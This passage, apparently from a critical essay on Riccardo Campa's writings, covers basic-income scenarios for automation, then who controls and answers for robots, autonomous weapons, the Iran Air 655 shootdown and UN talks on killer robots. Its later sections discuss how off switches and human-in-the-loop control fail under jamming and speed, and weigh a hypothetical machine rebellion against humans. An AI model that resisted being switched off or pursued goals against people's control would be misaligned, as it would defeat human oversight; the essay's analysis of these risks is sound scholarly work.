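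These arguments support different claims. The debt to Democritus and Galileo is owed to humanity's shared past, so a Kenyan has as strong a claim on the Japanese company as a Japanese citizen has. The argument from taxes favours those who paid for the research, and someone who never paid tax would get less. Neither argument directly justifies an equal income for the citizens of one country, and neither shows how much the company's engineers and investors should keep. Since a surgeon's skill also depends on past science and public education, the reasoning supports taxing high incomes in general at least as well as it supports public ownership of robots.

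The argument from Rousseau is a better basis for a citizen's income because it doesn't depend on what anyone contributed or on whether robots take the jobs.

### What the four scenarios leave out

Four two-way choices allow sixteen combinations, and Campa's scenarios cover five of them. He says he will not explore them all, but one omission is serious. No scenario combines growth and redistribution with an unchanged system, although many people who worry about automation want that combination.

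Krugman, one of them, observed that labour's share of income had fallen sharply in America since about 2000, and proposed a safety net with health care and a minimum income. Passerini and Seghezzi (2026), in an Italian working paper, note that employment and incomes have grown considerably over two centuries even though labour's share seems to have shrunk. Krugman's remedy could therefore be useful even if work never ends.

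Marx wanted society to own the means of production, which fits Campa's definition of system change. The sociologist James Hughes is harder to classify because his plan could begin without nationalising anything. He wanted to expand automation and a "social wage" gradually until everyone had an income as a right of citizenship. He warned the left that policies without this goal would disappoint, and the right that refusing it could provoke a revolt against free trade.

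Campa treats taxation inconsistently. In his "unplanned end of robots" scenario, taxation can ruin industry, yet his conclusion lists "social policies supported by taxation" as one form of the utopian outcome. He could reply that taxation is safe once the state owns industry and controls money, but citizens who already own the robots have little need to tax them. Even the share plan doesn't clearly meet his definition of system change, since Campa admits that Moravec says nothing about banks. The passage Campa quotes from Moravec also mixes the two methods. Moravec would collect corporate taxes from robot industries and pay them out as pensions, lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

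The scheme has another problem as a forecasting tool. The same combination of an unchanged system, no industrial policy and market incomes leads to the end of work in one scenario and the end of robots in another. Campa explains the difference by a great depression, which is not among his four choices. Politicians in the end-of-robots scenario also favour growth, so "degrowth" there describes the outcome rather than their beliefs.

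In some plausible futures, both work and robots remain. A 2021 article in the Portuguese journal *Cultivar* includes one in which society shares the remaining work fairly, and another in which higher productivity leads to higher wages and new demand. Campa treats shared work mainly as a transitional stage.

### How Campa revised the scheme

In 2014, Campa thought that an outcome between dystopia and utopia was most likely, with differences from country to country. In *Automation, Education, Unemployment* (2017), he now considered the planned end of work the most plausible scenario as well as the most desirable. He also softened it, explaining that "end of work" was hyperbole and that he now meant the gradual disappearance of salaried jobs, with people running small businesses to supplement a basic income. He expected music, art and social work to survive because people want human contact.

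Campa now called basic income the "social-democratic" solution and said it was probably the only one that could save capitalism from collapse. In his table three years earlier, he had required a change of system, which is quite different from saving capitalism. The social-democratic scenario had originally excluded Krugman's position but now in effect included it.

Campa cited as evidence of the scenario's plausibility that several governments were considering a basic income, with Finland in the lead. Swiss voters rejected one in June 2016. Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018. Over the year that researchers measured, recipients worked about six days more than a control group, and they reported greater well-being. Finland did not extend the payment to everyone.

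The result is some evidence against the fear that a basic income makes people idle. But it cannot show how people would live if there were hardly any jobs, because the recipients could still look for ordinary work and other people's taxes paid for the trial.

Italy did introduce a "citizenship income", but only for the poor, precarious workers and the long-term unemployed, and its government later cut it back. Siza (2025), in *Le logiche e i principi delle politiche di contrasto delle povertà*, recalls that supporters of the replacement measures thought the old scheme made people passive and wanted to move them into work. They objected to paying people who don't work, which is the central principle of Campa's preferred future.

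In *Three Scenarios of the Future of Work* (2019), Campa gave more attention to partial automation. Besides technological unemployment and the economists' belief that new jobs replace old ones, he described "hollowing out", in which machines eliminate mainly the jobs requiring average qualifications. Without corrective policies, a privileged minority would enjoy the benefits of automation while most people did precarious and degrading work. He traced this forecast back to Marx.

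The evidence for hollowing out is mixed. Siu and Jaimovich (2017) report that the share of people with middle-wage jobs fell sharply over four decades in the United States and other industrialised countries. In Europe, according to Sociology Lens' *Technology and precariousness*, routine work is strongly associated with precarious employment. According to an article on VoxEU, however, there is little if any net loss of mid-pay work once researchers count both new jobs and occupations whose pay has moved towards the middle, which they miss if they track only existing jobs at their old relative pay.

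Even so, hollowing out is a useful addition, because it covers Ayres's worry that technology can harm people who still have jobs. Jacobin's *No, Automation Isn't Going to Make Work Disappear* (2022) argues this from the left, saying that employers use new technology to worsen conditions and hold down wages. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) asks how AI will change the value of human expertise as well as the number of jobs, although its scenarios include the complete obsolescence of human labour.

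By 2025, Campa was offering governments a choice between new public jobs and a universal basic income. He mentions Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler, whose *Capitalist Manifesto* (1958) explains how everyone could live on capital, but his final recommendations leave out share ownership. He also relies on the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That right supports the public jobs better than the income, because a monthly payment doesn't give a job to someone who wants one.

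Campa argues that supporting everyone is affordable, citing a study in which the poorest 80 per cent of Americans owned only 16 per cent of the country's wealth. He reasons that if 300 million people lost their incomes, maintaining their level of wealth would cost relatively little. But people with few assets live on their wages, and a government would have to replace those wages every year.

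## Who controls a robot and who answers for it, in the home and in war

In the last two chapters of *Humans and Automata*, Campa discusses who controls a particular robot and who answers for the harm it does, questions that public ownership of robots would not settle.

### Codes that promise human control

The best-known code is the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave robots in a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

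In his own stories, Asimov explores how the laws go wrong. A robot that follows the first law cannot work as a surgeon, because it would have to cut the patient. Campa adds the case of a gunman whom nobody can stop without killing him. The robot can only negotiate, even if negotiation is bound to fail. Asimov later placed a law about protecting humanity above the other three, but the robot that breaks the first law to follow this new one destroys its own brain. Campa concludes that the laws suit a world at peace and rule out military robots from the start.

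Members of EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, wrote a code that regulates such robots instead. Its five principles are to keep robots under human control, prevent their illegal use, protect the data they hold, record what they do, and give each one a unique identifier. Under the first principle, operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. Campa compares the identifiers to car registration. A register would link every robot to an owner who is responsible for it, and the law could punish anyone who traded in unregistered robots.

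In 2011 Campa objected that "human control" is too vague to serve as a rule. Robots make more decisions for themselves as engineers make them more sophisticated, and control can mean anything from commanding every movement to letting the robot act alone while keeping an off switch. A code also has to specify which humans should have control. If anyone could stop any robot, no army would buy one, because enemy soldiers could stop it. If only owners could stop their robots, gangsters and terrorists would control theirs, and a security robot would control some people on behalf of others.

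The same difficulty arises at home. In 2006, Japan's economy ministry was drafting safety rules that would require household robots to have an off switch within easy reach. If the man with early dementia can switch off the care robot his daughter bought him, he may do so because he has forgotten what it is, and then miss his tablets. If only his daughter can switch it off, the robot may watch him all day against his wishes. When a rule requires that "operators" have control, the manufacturer still can't tell which of them is the operator.

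Campa illustrates the question of responsibility with a robot that injures a demonstrator. A court can punish a police officer who uses too much force, or accept a plea of self-defence, but a robot has no life to defend. The manufacturer would say that the police had misused its product. If the court then blamed the commander who sent the robot, Campa expected that police would never use robots for this purpose again, at least in countries under the rule of law. This seems too confident, because police forces answer for the injuries their dogs cause and still use dogs.

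Chapter 4 ends with five models of android, or human-like robot, that could raise ethical problems. Campa names them after figures from fiction, legend and history. NDR 114 is the household robot in the film *Bicentennial Man* who wants people to recognise him as human, and Galatea is the statue that came to life for the sculptor Pygmalion. Messalina was a Roman empress notorious for her affairs, and Gurdulù is a character in an Italo Calvino novel who does not know that he exists. The Golem is the clay creature of Jewish legend, and Campa later uses its name for the possibility that machines will fight against humans.

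Some writers reserve the word "android" for a conscious machine. One of them, the futurologist Ian Pearson, predicted conscious machines by 2020. Campa noted that such machines might claim rights, and that switching one off might look like murder, but he thought it was too early to deal with the problem. When he gave humans the authority to stop any robot at any time, he assumed that robots have no feelings.

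### The case against robotic weapons

Campa revisited the material of chapter 5 in a 2019 article, *De Bello Robotico*, whose section headings closely match the chapter's. He uses the US military's term "unmanned system" for a robotic weapon or vehicle with no human aboard, and groups these systems by where they operate. In the air, the Predator drone began as a spy plane and later carried missiles, while its successor, the Reaper, is mainly a weapon. Robots at sea mostly hunt for mines, and those on land mostly dispose of bombs. The number of American ground robots doing such work rose from 162 in 2004 to 5,800 in 2008. The dispute is mainly about robots that kill, since few people object to a robot that clears mines or carries the wounded.

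Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, warned that armies could not keep such weapons to themselves, because terrorists could copy the technology using parts sold to hobbyists. A Predator cost about 4 million dollars, but he put the price of a small drone with a satellite-guided autopilot at 250 dollars. Sharkey also argued that no sensors were good enough to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require, particularly when insurgents fight in a city. A sharper camera would only partly help, because a soldier also has to judge what people are doing, such as whether a man holding a rifle is attacking, guarding his sheep or trying to surrender.

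The journalist Andrew Brown asked what would happen to a robot that started shooting everyone less than four feet tall. Its owners would reprogram or destroy it, whereas a human who shot those people would stand trial. Brown feared that there could be war crimes without identifiable war criminals. Campa replies that designers, makers and users can share the responsibility, as they do for other products. A court can divide compensation among several companies, but sharing responsibility works less well for criminal guilt, because each party may have done a small part of the work carefully and none may have intended or foreseen the killing.

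P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology, and Lawrence Korb, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, worried about how robots affect the decision to go to war. Korb supports robotic weapons because they save soldiers' lives, but he expects governments to go to war more readily for the same reason. Voters restrain their leaders partly because their own families would do the fighting. Campa shows how this readiness could look attractive in a case like Rwanda, where Western governments would not risk their troops to stop the massacres but might have sent armed drones. He accepts that a leader could also use such drones to distract voters from trouble at home.

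Singer added that a rescue loses some of its moral worth when the rescuers risk nothing. Campa is right to worry less about this, since drones would still save people's lives.

### The paradox of controlled autonomy

Officials often promise that a human will stay "in the loop". Campa finds this paradoxical, because an army builds a machine to do what humans cannot and then expects humans to have the final say over it. He describes three situations in which commanders will want to make an exception.

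"Humans and Automata" gives three reasons why military robots may be allowed to fire without human permission. The first is that one operator may have to supervise many robots. Steering them all would be like playing five video games at once, so the operator can manage more of them only if each does more by itself. If several come under fire together, some will have to shoot back without permission. The second is that the enemy may jam the radio link. A robot that needs permission to fire is then harmless, and its designers will be tempted to let it decide alone whenever it loses contact. The third is speed, since a robot can trace a gunshot to its source and return fire before a human operator has noticed the shot.

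Campa also considers letting robots fire only at vehicles and other machines. He rejects this as a full solution because the enemy crews would survive and could keep shooting at nearby soldiers. He expects the exceptions to multiply as robots become more reliable, until humans are no longer on the battlefield or making the decisions.

The exceptions are less compelling when a robot has nobody to protect. If jamming cuts off an empty vehicle, it can stop or drive home, and the army may lose money but no soldiers. Campa relies on this fact when he asks who would risk instant death to kill a machine. Speed matters more on a ship under missile attack, where the crew will die if the defences wait. Fast return fire also doesn't resolve Sharkey's objection, because a robot can't tell from a muzzle flash who else is in the room.

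Jamming has other remedies. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam, so the pilot stays in control. But both have also developed drones that can follow a target by themselves in the last seconds of flight, as Campa would have expected.

An operator who cannot approve every shot can still decide beforehand where a robot may fire, for how long and at what kinds of target. This makes the paradox less severe, since a human still controls the limits. The limits protect civilians only while the situation stays roughly as the operator expected. An order to fire at any vehicle on a certain road may be reasonable when given but disastrous an hour later, if refugees start to use the road.

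### What happened to Iran Air Flight 655

Campa's main example of failed control is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard, including 66 children. The ship's computerised defence system, Aegis, was in a mode that left the decision to fire to the crew. According to Campa, the system identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and none of the eighteen people in the command team would take responsibility for contradicting the computer.

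The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded instead that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had made the information fit that expectation. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the ship's recorded data, Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and transmitted a civilian code. A crew member reported an F-14 after reading a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. Others then reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing.

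The crew therefore did not defer to a computer that was wrong, and would have done better to read its data more carefully. The displays made this harder than necessary, because operators had to compare successive altitude figures to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The case supports Campa's view that people decide badly under extreme pressure, but not his view that the crew obeyed the machine. His shorter example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Patriot missile units shot down two allied aircraft after misclassifying them as Iraqi rockets, is a better fit for his view about deferring to a machine.

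Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* that formal supervision can make human control merely symbolic, because people passively delegate their decisions to algorithms. They extend the warning to systems that only advise. An officer who receives a recommended target and has a few seconds to respond may have no independent reason to refuse it.

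### Statistics, war videos and a robot that eats plants

Campa is pragmatic about the risk that robots will kill by mistake, since humans do so too, and have also tortured prisoners and bombed cities on purpose. He argues that armies should therefore compare human control, machine control and mixtures of the two, and choose whichever achieves their aims with the fewest casualties on both sides. He uses "control" to mean the ability to stop a machine if things go badly wrong.

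The comparison with human soldiers is fair, and there would be a strong case for replacing a weapon with one that killed fewer civilians. But the statistics would come from past battles. When the enemy does something new, thousands of robots with the same software can all make the same mistake, which is less likely with soldiers because their mistakes vary. Robots would also remove only some of the cruelty that Campa describes, because they will carry out any order their program allows, even one a soldier might refuse, such as firing on a crowd. The off switch is also vulnerable, because an enemy who jams the link will usually disable the switch just as the robot starts to act alone.

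Singer and Korb also objected to the drone videos, some set to pop songs, that people watch online for entertainment. Campa hopes such videos could restrain governments by showing the public what war is really like. They might, since some viewers do react with indignation. But he also says the American authorities censor images of their own dead and release what suits their propaganda. Viewers who see only enemies die have little reason to demand an end to the war.

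Campa recommends countering alarm with accurate information, and gives the example of EATR, a robot that burns plants for fuel. Journalists reported that it would eat corpses on the battlefield, and its makers had to explain that it ran on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. Sharkey, Brown and Singer never relied on this rumour, so correcting it does not answer their arguments.

### A war between humans and machines

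Campa thinks a war between humans and machines is highly unlikely this century, and gives six reasons. Science may not be able to replicate consciousness. Even if it can, nobody understands consciousness well enough to build it. A conscious machine might be benevolent, since humans are the most aggressive predators evolution has produced. If machines did rebel, humans would have tanks, missiles, nuclear weapons and the robots that stayed loyal. Humans may also improve themselves through genetic engineering and brain implants. Finally, people and machines may merge so thoroughly that neither side would be purely human or purely mechanical.

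The first two reasons don't address Brown's point that a machine could be dangerous without consciousness, since a missile pursues a goal without knowing that it has one. The third shows that an alien mind need not be hostile, but it gives no reason to expect kindness, and a machine could do great harm by pursuing its goal without regard for people. The fourth is more a reason to hope for victory than to expect peace, because Campa himself calls the outcome of a rebellion "anything but certain". The last two depend on how fast humans change compared with machines, and Campa offers no evidence about that.

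Forecasts of robot soldiers have erred in the other direction, by expecting them too soon. When the Pentagon's research agency asked when humanoid robots could replace infantrymen, scientists said 2020 and soldiers said 2025. Both dates have passed, and armies still rely on human infantry. Robert Finkelstein, who ran the company behind EATR, was more cautious and said 2035.

Campa advises anyone who builds a robotic weapon to build another that can control and destroy it. He thinks this would be useful against a rebellious machine and, more plausibly, against a weapon that an enemy had captured. It would be a sensible precaution for a single drone, but the enemy could capture the second weapon too.

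### Whether states can agree on limits

Sharkey called for international legislation and suggested a moratorium before robotic weapons came into common use. Campa thinks a moratorium is impracticable, much as he thinks a few holdouts could defeat a worldwide ban on AI. He compares the arms race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves six months, and if both betray each other, each serves five years. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves ten years. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and serve five years instead of six months. Similarly, all states might be safer without robotic weapons, but none wants to be the only one without them.

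The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma choose once and cannot talk to each other, whereas states negotiate for years and can inspect one another and leave a treaty if others cheat. Campa says that states may agree not to use a weapon but will not agree to give it up, including chemical, bacteriological and nuclear weapons. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibit their members from keeping the weapons they cover. He also cites the absence of nerve gas from the battlefields of the Second World War, but only Germany had any.

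A better reason for doubt is that inspectors would struggle to check a ban on autonomy. They can count missiles or test a factory for chemicals, but a drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't. Its owner may also be able to remove the need for permission by changing the software.

Campa believes that states can agree on rules for using robotic weapons, and they are now trying to do so. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution at the United Nations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. Seven countries wanted negotiators to finish a draft treaty in 2027, while a Peruvian ambassador proposed 2028.

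The talks in Geneva ended on 21 November. The 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, though nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Arms producers such as the United States and Russia raised opposition that left it unclear whether any new rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

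Campa expected powerful states to resist giving up these weapons, and two of them did. The support for a binding ban is harder to explain with his dilemma, because every player in it has the same reason to refuse. That support makes more sense if many of the supporters have few such weapons to lose and fear their neighbours' weapons.

A moratorium would also be harder to arrange now than when Sharkey proposed it, because governments would have to persuade armies to withdraw weapons in the middle of a war rather than persuade them not to start building. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that supporters of a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

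In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a much narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover drones or other conventional weapons. A wider agreement would need to specify which humans have control and when, a question Campa raised in 2011, because "human control" could describe an officer who checks every target, one who switches on an automatic gun and leaves, or the crew of the *Vincennes*.
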